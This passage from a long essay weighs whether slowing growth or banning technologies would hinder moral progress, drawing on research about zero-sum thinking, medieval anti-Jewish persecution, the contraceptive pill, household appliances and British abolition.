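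The same result limits how far growth can make people more generous, because growth would have to keep accelerating. To stay one percentage point above its average for the previous five years, the growth rate would have to rise by a third of a point every year. An economy growing at 2 per cent would need to be growing at 12 per cent thirty years later.

The evidence is too weak to settle which version is right. The effect was not significant among richer countries, where Friedman found most of his examples. It also disappeared when Davis and Knauss compared each country only with itself over time. But most countries had just one or two figures, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Davis and Knauss don't claim to have shown that changes in growth cause changes in attitudes.

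The survey question also doesn't measure tolerance. Someone can want a generous welfare state that excludes immigrants, or want a small government but give a lot to charity.

### What zero-sum thinkers want

Zero-sum thinking, the belief that one person's or group's gain is another's loss, is closer to the rivalry that Friedman describes. For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2026), Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues surveyed about 20,400 Americans between 2020 and 2023. They asked whether people agreed that if one ethnic group becomes richer, this generally comes at the expense of others, and they asked similar questions about income classes, non-citizens and trade between countries. People who gave a zero-sum answer to one question tended to do so on the rest, so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

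Younger Americans were more zero-sum than older ones, who grew up when the incomes of the poorer half of the country were rising fast. But people might also become less zero-sum as they age. To separate the two explanations, Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which had asked people in 72 countries whether people can get rich only at the expense of others. After taking age into account, they found that people were less zero-sum if their country's economy had grown faster during their first 20 years.

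The difference was small. Someone who grew up with 4 per cent annual growth would score about 0.015 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than someone who grew up with none. A single survey question is a crude measure, so the true link may be stronger, but this result gives little reason to expect slow growth alone to make a tolerant society intolerant.

Treating zero-sum thinking as moral decline would also be a mistake. In Chinoy and colleagues' survey, Americans who thought in zero-sum terms were more likely to want tighter limits on immigration, but also more likely to support redistribution from rich to poor, universal health care, and affirmative action for women and Black Americans. Someone who thinks the rich made their money at other people's expense has an obvious reason to support redistribution. The link with immigration was the weakest of those the researchers focused on.

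Zero-sum thinking is sometimes correct. Slavery, for example, enriched some people at the expense of others. Black Americans think in more zero-sum terms on average than other Americans, and those who report having enslaved ancestors do so even more. If everyone in a society believed that everyone gained, they would find it hard to notice this kind of injustice.

These results are hard to reconcile with Friedman's view that growth makes people both more welcoming to immigrants and more generous to the poor. If growth makes people think in less zero-sum terms, it might help immigrants but weaken support for redistribution, so tolerance and generosity need not rise and fall together. Chinoy and colleagues found that zero-sum thinkers were more in favour of government responsibility, on the same survey question that Davis and Knauss used. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other,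 because growth during childhood and a recent acceleration in growth could have different effects.

A society can also become more tolerant of one group without becoming more tolerant of others. In 2016, when Italians were on average no richer than in 2000, their parliament legalised civil unions for same-sex couples. In 2019, the anti-immigrant League won more Italian votes than any other party in the European elections. Perhaps people with stagnant incomes can still accept a group that they don't see as competing with them for jobs or housing.

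Chinoy and colleagues also found that Americans whose families had moved up the income ranking were less zero-sum in their thinking, but those whose families had moved down were not clearly more so. Families can change places in the ranking even when total income stays the same. If moving up changes how people think, a society with no growth but plenty of mobility could be less zero-sum than one in which everybody stays in the class they were born into.

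But zero-sum attitudes can outlast the conditions that produced them. Americans who grew up in counties where slavery was more common in 1860 still think in more zero-sum terms. Experience may not correct these attitudes. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) finds that in some situations where everyone could gain, people still do better for themselves by acting as if someone must lose. After a long stagnation, voters might oppose lifting a technology ban because a company or a rival country would profit, even if the voters themselves would gain too.

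### Cold summers and attacks on Jews

Sudden hardship, unlike slow growth, has often been dangerous for minorities. In *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, Anderson, Johnson and Koyama studied 1,366 expulsions of and violent attacks on Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. Because cold summers damaged harvests, the researchers could use the weather to see what happened when people suddenly became poorer.

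In any five-year period, a Jewish community had about a 2 per cent chance of suffering persecution. If the growing seasons of the previous five years had been about a third of a degree colder than usual, the chance rose to between 3 and 3.5 per cent. Spain and Portugal expelled all their Jews in the 1490s, for reasons that may have had little to do with the weather, and leaving out those expulsions cuts the increase to about half a percentage point. Future temperatures did not predict persecution, which makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident.

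The effect was about twice as strong in places with a short history of stable government. Medieval rulers often protected Jewish moneylenders because they could tax them heavily, but weak rulers could not stop hungry crowds from attacking them. Harvests failed across northern Europe from 1315, and in 1320 a French peasant movement known as the Shepherds' Crusade attacked Jews in Toulouse, Albi and many other towns. The king protected Jews where he could, but massacres took place where royal authority was weak.

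After about 1600, cold weather no longer made persecution of Jews more likely. Most of Europe was still poor, and farms outside England and the Netherlands were hardly more productive than before. Yet in Germany the number of persecutions in the data fell from 335 before 1600 to 24 afterwards. Adjusted for the number of Jewish communities and the years they existed, the rate fell by a factor of more than six. In Poland, the adjusted rate rose slightly. Anderson and colleagues attribute the change mostly to stronger states and partly to better-connected grain markets, which made local crop failures less disastrous. In a VoxEU summary of an earlier version of the paper, they note that religious tolerance rose before either democracy or modern economic growth.

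This counts against the idea that tolerance always needs growth, but it is a poor example of moral progress in the narrow sense of people becoming better at moral judgement. Anti-Jewish books and images remained common, and rulers still protected Jews largely because Jews were useful to them. A strong state can also turn on the people it used to protect, as the Holocaust showed.

### Mill's stationary state

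John Stuart Mill thought that an end to growth might be an improvement. His *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) discusses a "stationary state" in which capital and population have stopped growing, a prospect many earlier economists had dreaded. Mill disliked the "trampling, crushing, elbowing" of a society in which everybody was trying to get ahead, and he wrote that a stationary economy "implies no stationary state of human improvement". He expected people to get better at the art of living once they were no longer absorbed in getting ahead.

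Friedman thinks growth makes people less competitive, whereas Mill thought people would compete less once they stopped pursuing growth. But Mill was describing a society with a limited population, limits on inheritance, and no poverty. His ideal version also assumes that nobody wants to be richer, which excludes the rivalry that worries Friedman. Mill also admitted that, until people learned to want better things, a struggle for riches was preferable to letting them "rust and stagnate".

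Invention would also continue in Mill's stationary state. He expected industry to keep improving, with people using the gains to work less instead of producing more. If output per hour rose by 1 per cent a year and output per person stayed the same, a 40-hour working week would shrink to 20 hours in about 70 years. People with that much extra leisure might well feel they lived better than their parents, which is what Friedman thinks matters. A ban broad enough to stop productivity from rising would rule this out too.

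Modern post-growth economists share some of Mill's hopes. In *Post-growth*, Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025) argue that societies should aim for human wellbeing within environmental limits instead of higher GDP. Like Friedman, they accept that economic slowdowns carry social and political risks, and they study how to remove those risks by making welfare less dependent on growth. They also accept that the politics of the transition is an unsolved problem.

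*It depends* (2024), a review of the subject, distinguishes two fears. One is that an economy without growth will start to shrink. The other is that too little growth will harm society even if the economy never shrinks. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) tests the first fear by simulating many interacting firms, workers and banks. The simulated economy survived without productivity growth. Unemployment was lower and steadier, and workers received a larger share of income, but inflation was higher, big companies gained market share and economic crises were more common. If sudden hardship is what endangers minorities, more frequent crises are a serious drawback.

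### Which kind of slowdown a ban would cause

If average income grows by 2 per cent a year, it is 81 per cent higher after thirty years. At 0.5 per cent a year it is 16 per cent higher, and if it shrinks by 1 per cent a year it is 26 per cent lower. As long as most people share in the gains, even slow growth lets them live better than their parents did. With zero growth, people can still earn more as they gain experience, but on average they earn no more than their parents did at the same age.

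A ban on mirror bacteria would hardly affect growth, because no industry uses them. The main economic loss would be future medicines, and chemists may be able to make some of those in other ways.

A ban on developing more capable AI could cost much more, but it would not by itself stop growth, because people could keep using existing systems and improving other technologies. Suppose AI had raised growth to 6 per cent and a ban brought it back to 2 per cent. Friedman's theory predicts little harm, since most people could still get ahead. Davis and Knauss's result suggests that people would be less generous for a few years, possibly while governments were deciding how the ban should work and who should bear its costs.

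If a ban covered most new general-purpose tools, growth would probably fade over decades as discoveries became harder to make. Friedman's argument is most worrying in this case, because nearly everybody would stop getting ahead and the stagnation could last for generations. Shorter working hours would help little, since people could not keep cutting them without producing less.

A ban could make people poorer if it took away technology they already relied on, such as synthetic DNA or large data centres. It could also leave them unable to respond to new problems. For example, a disease might destroy much of the world's wheat after the ban had stopped biologists from developing tools to breed resistant plants. People would then face the kind of sudden scarcity that set off attacks on Jews in medieval Europe.

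But a catastrophe on the scale Bostrom fears could make people much poorer than any of these bans would. If a narrow ban prevented even one such catastrophe, it would probably do far more to protect tolerance than the small amount of lost growth would have.

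## Contraception, household technology and women's emancipation

A technology can also change moral attitudes without making anyone richer. Many economists credit the contraceptive pill and the washing machine with helping women gain more control over their work, money and family lives. If they are right, a ban that prevented such inventions could preserve an injustice that people would otherwise have ended, and nobody would know that the ban had this effect.

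### How a technology can change morals

Philosophers call this process techno-moral change. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, describe six ways in which it happens.

| What the technology changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The options people have | Ventilators could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working. Doctors had to decide whether they could take its organs, and adopted a new definition of death. |
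| The cost of an option | Reliable contraception made sex outside marriage much less risky. |
| Whom people can have relationships with | Transport and telephones connect people with distant strangers, whose interests they may come to care about. |
| What people expect of each other | Once workers had email on their phones, many employers expected them to answer promptly. |
| Who has power | Car buyers who could compare prices online no longer had to trust the salesperson. |
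| How people see a situation | Ultrasound pictures led some parents to see a foetus as a separate being. |

Danaher and Sætra describe changes in what people believe is right, whether or not those beliefs are correct, so the same mechanisms can make a society worse. For example, phone cameras help citizens expose police brutality but also help a strict religious community catch a girl who breaks its rules.

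Technology seldom settles a moral question alone. Someone who already believed that a foetus deserved protection probably became surer after seeing an ultrasound picture, whereas someone who didn't might have seen a patient with a condition to prevent. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that moral concepts shape the effects of a technology. One of its examples is "reproductive autonomy". A woman can have contraceptive pills without anyone thinking she has a right to them, and that right is easier to claim once it has a name. Somebody has to develop such concepts and persuade others to use them, so it is hard to separate the effect of an invention from that of moral argument.

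### The pill and American state laws

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. By 1965, 41 per cent of married women under 30 who used contraception were taking it. But in most states, a doctor could not legally prescribe it to an unmarried woman under 21 without her parents' consent.

Between 1960 and 1976 this changed state by state, mostly for reasons that had little to do with contraception. The government could send men to fight in Vietnam at 18, but they could not vote until 21. After years of argument, a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971. Many states also lowered the age of majority, which incidentally let 18-year-old women consent to medical treatment.

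Whether a 19-year-old could easily get the pill therefore depended on when she was born and where she lived, which gave economists a natural experiment. *More Power to the Pill* (Bailey, 2006) compared the date of each state's change with 1960 statistics on its residents' education, wages, family size and household appliances. Of the characteristics it tested, only the proportion of Catholics clearly predicted the date.

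Suppose the share of women graduates who married before 23 fell from 50 to 40 per cent in a state that changed its law, but only from 50 to 43 per cent in a state that had not yet done so. The extra fall of three percentage points in the first state is the estimated effect of access to the pill. Anything that affected both states equally, such as a national feminist movement, does not change the estimate.

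Those figures are invented, but the real estimates are similar. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) found that legal access to the pill reduced the share of women graduates who married before 23 by two or three percentage points. This was between a quarter and just over a third of the total fall between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s.

Goldin and Katz also think the pill helped women enter the professions. Women made up 10 per cent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 per cent in 1980. Before the pill, a woman who started a long course had to give up sex or risk a pregnancy that might end her studies. The pill removed most of that risk. It also let other people put off marriage, so a woman who finished law school at 25 still had plenty of possible husbands. Even women who never took the pill benefited from these later marriages. In Goldin and Katz's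 model, some women without good career prospects are worse off, because men begin to prefer wives who can earn more.

Goldin and Katz estimate that access to the pill explains most of the increase between 1970 and 1990 in the share of women graduates working as lawyers or doctors (including dentists and vets). This result is weaker than their result about marriage because it compares women born in different years across the whole country. Anything else that affected the same generation could produce the same pattern, such as Congress's 1972 ban on sex discrimination in federally funded colleges. Goldin and Katz think such laws came slightly too late to start the change, and they find the revival of feminism the hardest rival explanation to assess.

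Using differences between states, Bailey found that early access to the pill raised the share of women aged 26 to 30 in the workforce by about 8 per cent. Bailey, Hershbein and Miller (2012), in *The Opt-In Revolution?*, found that early access raised women's hourly wages by 8 per cent by the age of 50. They attribute 10 per cent of the narrowing of the gender pay gap in the 1980s, and 30 per cent in the 1990s, to the pill.

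The explanation for these results was that the pill let women have children later, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first seemed. Bailey first reported that early access reduced the share of mothers who had their first child before 22 by seven to nine percentage points. In *Erratum and Addendum* (Bailey, 2009), she traced most of this to coding errors, one of which gave a small group of women 100 times too much weight. The corrected figure is 0.9 to 1.5 points. A fuller analysis still found slightly fewer first births among women aged 18 to 21, and no clear effect at ages when the laws should not have mattered.

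### Was it really abortion?

Caitlin Myers's *Power of the pill or power of abortion?* (2012) raised a more serious problem. Economists disagreed about when each state had given young women access to the pill, so Myers went back to statutes, court rulings and newspaper reports. Her dates differed from Bailey's for 20 states and from Goldin and Katz's for 27. Earlier researchers had accounted for when abortion became legal, but not for when unmarried minors could get an abortion without telling their parents. Young women often gained that right at about the same time as access to the pill, so the effects of abortion could easily be mistaken for effects of the pill.

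When the analysis used the new dates and included both kinds of law, access to the pill had little or no effect on how many women married or gave birth young. Legal abortion reduced the share of women who gave birth before 19 by 2.8 percentage points, or by 5 points where minors could consent to it themselves. It also reduced the share who married before 19 by 4.1 to 5.5 points, largely because fewer couples married in a hurry after an unplanned pregnancy. The published version, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (Myers, 2017), reached the same conclusion.

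The pill had little effect on births despite its reliability, possibly because more young women had sex once they could get it. Suppose 20 out of 100 teenage women have sex in a given year and 30 per cent of them become pregnant, which makes six pregnancies. If the pill halves the risk but twice as many have sex, there are still six pregnancies. Myers found signs of a similar effect, as young women with access to the pill started having sex earlier.

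Myers did not measure effects on careers in this work, so her findings don't rule them out. A woman might apply to medical school because she is confident that she can avoid pregnancy, even if the average number of pregnancies stays the same. But abortion seems to have affected work too. *The Economic Effects of Abortion Access*, a review by the Institute for Women's Policy Research, reports that access to abortion raised women's participation in the workforce by 2 percentage points, and Black women's by 6.9.

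If Myers is right, a change in the law caused much of what people have credited to an invention. Abortion is thousands of years old, and antibiotics and better surgical methods had made it much safer by the 1960s. The sudden change in the early 1970s was in whether doctors could legally perform it.

### Sex before marriage

The case that the pill changed sexual morality is stronger. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) presents an economic model of how this could happen. In the model, a birth outside marriage would harm a daughter's prospects, so parents spend time and effort teaching her that premarital sex is shameful. Poorer parents do less of this because their daughters have less to lose. Churches and governments also disapprove of premarital sex, partly because they would have to support children born outside marriage.

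As contraception improves, premarital sex becomes less likely to lead to a birth, so parents and churches have less reason to discourage it. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that a woman having sex without contraception has roughly an 85 per cent chance of pregnancy in a year, and that modern methods cut this to below 5 per cent. On this account, people began having premarital sex before they stopped believing it was wrong. American figures are consistent with this. In 1968 about 40 per cent of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only about 15 per cent of women thought it acceptable. By 1983 the share who thought it acceptable had tripled.

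The increase in sex outside marriage also led to more births outside marriage, since no contraceptive is perfect and some couples used none. Danaher and Sætra describe the economist Marina Adshade's argument that these births then became less shameful simply because they were common. Few people would have expected better contraception to make unmarried motherhood more acceptable.

It is less clear whether any of this is moral progress in the narrow sense. In the model, parents stop teaching the old rule because it is no longer worth the effort, not because they realise that shaming unmarried mothers was cruel, and they would teach it again if contraception disappeared. Real parents probably thought about the cruelty too. But to the extent that the model is right, the change made people more tolerant without improving their moral judgement, which they would need in order to revise a ban.

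When women could become scientists, judges and legislators in large numbers, many more people could check the evidence for a rule and argue against it.

### Washing machines and housework

In 1890, only 24 per cent of American homes had running water. According to an Econlib (2003) summary of research, the average household carried about 9,000 gallons of water and seven tons of coal around the home each year. Women did most of the washing by hand on a scrubbing board.

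Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005), in *Engines of Liberation*, argue that electrical appliances freed married women to take jobs. In their model, appliances become cheaper, and each household decides whether to buy them and whether the wife should go out to work. When they matched the model to American data, better household technology accounted for more than half of the rise in married women's employment over the twentieth century. They relied on an estimate that households spent 58 hours a week on cooking, laundry and cleaning in 1900 and 18 in 1975.

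The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan had already cast doubt on this story in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Before industrialisation, men chopped wood, children carried water, and many middle-class families paid servants or laundresses. Gas, running water and washing machines replaced much of that labour but left the wife to do most of what remained, often alone. Standards also rose, so families that had once changed clothes weekly began to expect clean ones every day. The sociologist Joann Vanek had found in 1974 that full-time housewives worked about 52 hours a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, although appliances spread to most homes in between.

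Part of the disagreement comes from counting different people. The average for all women falls if more women take jobs and women with jobs do less housework, even if housewives' hours stay the same. In 2009, the economist Valerie Ramey estimated that the average for all women of working age fell by only about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, then by about twelve more by 2005. The larger fall came after most homes already had the main appliances, while married women were entering paid work in large numbers. This suggests that many women cut back on housework because they had jobs, as well as taking jobs because they had less housework.

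The same problem affects simple comparisons of women with and without appliances, because a woman with a wage can more easily afford a washing machine. Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation* sets out the rival view that changing norms and better jobs brought women into work. *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation* tries to avoid the problem using American census data from 1960 and 1970. It predicts whether a married woman owned an appliance from how common it was among single women in her state, which her own decision to work could hardly affect. The study still finds that appliances helped to bring married women into work, though states where appliances were common could differ in other ways.

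Comparisons between countries suggest that cheaper household appliances had a modest effect on women's employment. Cavalcanti and Tavares, in *Assessing the Engines of Liberation*, found that more women worked where appliances had become cheaper relative to other goods. They estimated that cheaper appliances accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the rise in British women's labour force participation between 1975 and 1999. Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez (2025), in *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation*, studied Peru, where women's participation has risen by about 23 percentage points since 1993 while imported appliances became cheaper. Men's participation hardly changed. The timing suggests a link, but many other things changed in Peru over those decades.

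Electricity by itself does not always have this effect. Taryn Dinkelman found in 2011 that a programme to electrify rural South Africa raised women's employment by about nine percentage points within five years. But when Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered cheap connections to randomly chosen Kenyan villages, they found little economic benefit, partly because the households were too poor to buy many electrical appliances.

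Medicine may have mattered as much as appliances. Until the mid-1930s, childbirth was the second most common cause of death among American women of childbearing age, and it left many more disabled. Stefania Albanesi and Claudia Olivetti argue in *Gender Roles and Medical Progress* (2016) that antibiotics, blood banks and better obstetric care made it possible for more mothers to work. The people who developed penicillin were not trying to change the role of women. The medical explanation fits the period from 1930 to 1960 better than the pill does, because women in those years were both having more children and taking more jobs.

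### Japan without the pill and Romania without abortion

Japan did not approve the low-dose pill until 1999, nearly forty years after the United States approved its first contraceptive pill. Doctors could prescribe stronger hormone pills for menstrual problems, and some women used them as contraceptives, but most couples relied on condoms. Abortion had been widely available since the late 1940s. Nearly every household had a washing machine by the mid-1970s.

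Sexual attitudes in Japan changed before the country approved the pill in 1999. In surveys by the broadcaster NHK, the share of people who thought couples should not have sex before marriage fell from 58 per cent in 1973 to about a quarter in 1998. People also married later and had fewer children. Condoms and abortion may have lowered the risks enough for the economic model to apply, but the pill itself was evidently not essential to these changes.

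Women's careers changed much more slowly. Goldin and Katz, writing soon after the pill's approval, noted that Japanese women's economic position had hardly improved, and suggested that a contraceptive women controlled themselves might be important to improving it. Later employment figures count against this suggestion. Between 2000 and 2019 the share of working-age Japanese women with jobs rose from about 57 to about 71 per cent, more than in the United States, although only about 3 per cent of women of childbearing age used the pill. Many of the jobs were part-time, and few women became managers. In 2018 Tokyo Medical University admitted that it had lowered women's entrance exam scores for years to keep their numbers down, a barrier that contraception could not have removed.

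In October 1966 Romania's Communist government, which wanted a larger population, banned abortion for most women under Decree 770. Abortion had been legal since 1957 and was the main way Romanians limited family size. Modern contraceptives were also very hard to get. The average number of children per woman rose from 1.9 in 1966 to 3.7 in 1967.

But the birth rate fell again, and by the early 1980s it was close to its old level. Women had turned to withdrawal, smuggled contraceptives and illegal abortions. The state responded with harsher enforcement, including compulsory gynaecological examinations at some workplaces. By 1989 Romania had by far the highest maternal death rate in Europe, and illegal abortions had killed around 10,000 women.

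Most Romanian women had jobs while abortion was banned, because the government wanted their labour as well as their children. Economists who measure emancipation by counting women in work could therefore miss how little freedom those women have. The ban also failed to turn people against abortion. The new government lifted it within days of the revolution in December 1989, and in 1990 there were about three abortions for every birth.

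Because Romanian women evaded the abortion ban, Romania is an unreliable guide to what would happen under a ban that nobody could escape. An AI guardian able to stop every illegal abortion would have prevented the deaths from botched ones, but women would have had many more children they did not want.

### Technology, law and campaigning

The estimates can't be added up to give technology a percentage of the credit, because the causes depend on one another. Suppose a woman can become a lawyer only if she has reliable contraception and a law school will admit her. Without both, she can't become a lawyer, so a researcher who studied only contraception could give it all the credit, and one who studied only admissions could give all the credit to admissions.

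Campaigners also helped to create the technology. Margaret Sanger illegally opened the first American birth control clinic in 1916. According to Goldin and Katz's history of the pill, she persuaded the heiress Katharine Dexter McCormick in 1950 to fund research on an oral contraceptive. In 1953, McCormick promised to pay for the biologist Gregory Pincus's work until he finished. Without these two women, the pill would probably have arrived later.

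Some of the change in attitudes came too early for the pill to explain. In the late 1930s only about a fifth of Americans approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. By 1972, when unmarried women had only just gained easy access to the pill, about two-thirds did. Appliances and medicine could have contributed, and so could seeing wives and mothers go out to work, especially during the Second World War. Women had also won the vote in 1920, before the pill existed and before most households had washing machines.

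On this evidence, technology made emancipation easier and probably faster, particularly by making childbirth safer and sex less likely to cause pregnancy. But several technologies could partly replace one another, and who benefited and when often depended on the law. A society that lost one of these technologies would probably have found another route to emancipation, although many women might have died or grown old before it did. Emancipation would have been much harder without any of them.

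Some people foresaw the general direction. Thomas Edison told *Good Housekeeping* in 1912 that electricity would free women's energy for broader and more constructive work. In 1931 the novelist H. G. Wells, whom Bailey quotes, predicted that Sanger's movement would be the most influential of all time within a hundred years. We remember these forecasts because they turned out fairly well, and an official could not have used either one to decide which inventions to protect. The details were much harder to predict. The chemists who made the pill's ingredients were working on hormones with many medical uses, and American regulators first approved the drugs in 1957 for menstrual disorders.

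Better forecasting might not have helped, because people judge a forecast by the values they already hold. In 1873 Congress passed the Comstock Law, which treated contraceptives as obscene and banned them from the mail. Twenty-two states still had some general prohibition on selling them in 1960. If an official in 1873 had correctly predicted that contraception would lead to widespread sex before marriage, most of Congress would have seen this as a reason to strengthen the ban.

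If Congress had been able to have an AI guardian enforce the Comstock Law, Sanger's clinic could never have opened, and few women would have learned from experience what it was like to choose when to have children. This is a strong reason not to let a guardian enforce prohibitions that rest on contested moral views. A ban on mirror bacteria is safer in this respect, because it rests on the fear that they would kill people, and hardly anyone's way of life depends on making them.

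## Moral change that did not wait for new technology

Women's emancipation partly needed new inventions, but not all moral progress does, so a ban on most new technology would not necessarily stop it. The best-known evidence is the British campaign against slavery. No machine replaced the enslaved workers on the sugar plantations. After Britain freed them, planters brought in indentured labourers from India, who cut the cane by hand.

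In the 1780s few Britons expected slavery to end, and their ships dominated the Atlantic slave trade. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to abolish the trade. Parliament banned it in 1807. In 1833 almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, and Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the empire. In 1838 it ended the forced "apprenticeship" that followed. But Britain was industrialising throughout the campaign, so historians have long argued about how much economic change contributed to abolition.

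### Whether slavery had stopped paying

The historian Eric Williams gave the most famous economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped pay for British industry, but that the sugar colonies declined after American independence. They had poor soil, heavy debts and more sugar than their protected market in Britain could absorb, so British capitalists turned against them. Williams admired some of the abolitionists, but he wrote that "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation".

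Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain gave up the slave trade when its slave system was near its greatest potential, whereas if Williams was right, the decline should have come before abolition. According to The New York Review of Books, Drescher's figures show that trade with the West Indian colonies grew sharply from the early 1780s to 1800, and that its share of British overseas trade began a long decline only well after 1807. The historian David Eltis found that demand was rising too. British sugar consumption grew by 80 per cent between 1785 and 1805, even though sugar became more expensive.

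Abolition itself caused much of the later decline. Deaths outnumbered births on most sugar plantations, and planters could no longer buy replacements from Africa. Between 1807 and 1834 the enslaved population fell by about a quarter in the newer sugar colonies and a tenth in Jamaica.

Britain also paid heavily to end slavery. The government gave slaveholders £20 million in compensation and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) cites an estimate that the whole effort, including naval patrols and higher sugar prices, cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

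This evidence is enough to reject the claim that Britain abolished slavery because slavery had become unprofitable. It doesn't rule out a weaker version of Williams's argument, which is that industry was growing so fast that a shrinking share of powerful people depended on slavery, even while it remained profitable.

### Markets and factories

The historian Thomas Haskell suggested in 1985 that markets had changed people's consciences. People rarely feel responsible for distant suffering if they can't see how to prevent it. Haskell thought trade taught people to keep promises to strangers and consider the remote effects of their actions. Someone with those habits could more easily connect the sugar in their tea with a plantation in Jamaica, and think of something to do about it.

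Haskell was replying to David Brion Davis, who had argued that attacking slavery served the new industrial class by making wage labour look free by comparison. The Berkley Center's *Adam Rothman’s Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar* describes Haskell's objection that class interest could not explain why abolitionism began or why it became effective.

But markets alone can't explain the rise of opposition to slavery either. The Dutch were expert traders, yet they never had a mass movement against slavery and kept it in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. The slave trade itself required merchants to plan years ahead and honour contracts across an ocean.

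Figueroa and Fouka tested the link with industry by studying about 12,000 antislavery petitions that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. They had no yearly record of industry in each parish, so they used coal deposits and medieval water mills to predict where it would grow. Over the period, petitions rose about 19 per cent more in parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and 21 per cent more in parishes with the most mills than in those with none. Predicting mill sites from water flow and land slope gave a much larger effect, so the size of the link is uncertain.

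Figueroa and Fouka also looked at how members of Parliament voted in 1833. Manufacturers were more likely than other members to support low compensation for slaveholders and better terms for the people being freed. Only one manufacturer had links to a plantation, compared with 30 per cent of merchants, 15 per cent of the gentry and 7 per cent of members with noble titles. Nobles if anything opposed slavery less than merchants did, despite having fewer links to plantations, which suggests that money alone did not decide the votes. Manufacturers also talked more about harm and fairness in their speeches, including speeches on other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka found no sign that manufacturers voted against slavery because they wanted free trade, which is the motive Williams's account would suggest.

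These results weaken the case that abolition owed nothing to new technology. Steam engines and spinning machines gave money and influence to people who had little to lose from abolition and whose values favoured it, though the machines did not do the work of slaves. But this doesn't explain how the movement began. Quakers in Pennsylvania and nearby colonies forbade their members to own slaves in 1776, and Pennsylvania began to abolish slavery gradually in 1780, when it had hardly any factories.

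### How slavery became somebody's fault

Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, thinks the British abolition movement was unlikely to arise. In *Moral Capital* (2006), he argues that many Britons already felt slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. He compares them to people today, himself included, who can see the moral case against eating meat and eat it anyway.

In Brown's account, the American Revolution gave people a reason to act against slavery. British writers mocked slaveholders for demanding liberty, and Americans replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side was trying to free anyone, but their accusations made it harder to regard slavery as just the way the world worked, and opposing it became a sign of virtue. After Britain lost the war, Quakers and evangelical Christians took up the cause, partly because it helped them with other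 aims, such as making piety fashionable. Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, made the cause his life's work.

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force. The second claim is too strong. Pennsylvania acted against slavery before the British movement existed, and the slaves of Haiti freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. Brown was more careful in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said the movement was unlikely to start, but that success became far more likely once campaigners were raising the issue in every generation.

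Nobody can rerun history to check this, but comparisons with other countries offer some evidence for it. France had distinguished opponents of slavery, but they never won lasting mass support. Wealth, literacy and trade may have made a movement possible without making one certain.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses Brown's work to argue that values are sometimes in flux and could settle in very different ways. Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) notes that Brown stresses the unusual moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) objects that MacAskill gives moral campaigners too much credit and neglects revolts, wars and the money that bought off slaveholders.

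The objection is fair. A huge revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 helped convince British politicians that slavery could not continue safely, and the United States abolished slavery only after a civil war. A guardian ordered to prevent all political violence might have kept slavery going in both places.

### Religious toleration and the law on homosexuality

Religious toleration also advanced in societies with slow technological change. In 1573 the nobles of Poland and Lithuania agreed not to fight one another over religion, while Catholics and Protestants were massacring each other in France. Their country was agricultural and much poorer than today's rich countries. The most relevant technology was printing, which was already more than a century old and had spread the religious disputes as well as the arguments for toleration. The agreement was partly a practical way to avoid civil war,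 so it is weaker evidence of better moral judgement than the antislavery movement is.

In 1791 revolutionary France adopted a penal code that left out sodomy, along with blasphemy and other religious offences. The lawmakers wanted to punish only acts that harmed others or society. That idea had spread through books, and no invention prompted the change. French police went on harassing gay men, so the law changed much more than attitudes did.

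In England, a government committee recommended in 1957 that sex between men in private no longer be a crime, and Parliament agreed ten years later. Britain was by then rich and fairly secure, and television and cheap paperbacks helped people discuss the subject. Contraception may have helped by separating sex from having children, but the committee reported before the pill was on sale.

Figueroa and Fouka note that the share of Americans who approved of same-sex relations rose from 20 per cent in 1990 to 60 per cent in 2020. The rise began before most people had the internet, though the internet may have contributed. A more direct cause was that many gay people came out to their families and friends, and organised politically during the AIDS epidemic.

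### Safety and concern for outsiders

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell offer a theory of when people extend moral concern to outsiders. They start with the water flea. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. Armour takes resources to grow, so fleas in safe water do better without it.

Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders works in a similar way. For early humans, strangers could bring violence, disease or competition for scarce food, but they could also be allies, trading partners or spouses. In their account, people therefore evolved a response that varies by degree with their surroundings. Those who grow up with signs of danger from other groups tend to limit their moral concern to their own group, while those who grow up in safety can extend it further.

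They call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because they expect it to become widespread and stable only where life is secure and productive. Security makes this morality possible but does not guarantee it. In their account, British abolitionists also needed cheap print, a literate public, free speech and a government that responded to opinion. The abolitionists used these to publish the writings of former slaves and distribute drawings of the conditions on slave ships.

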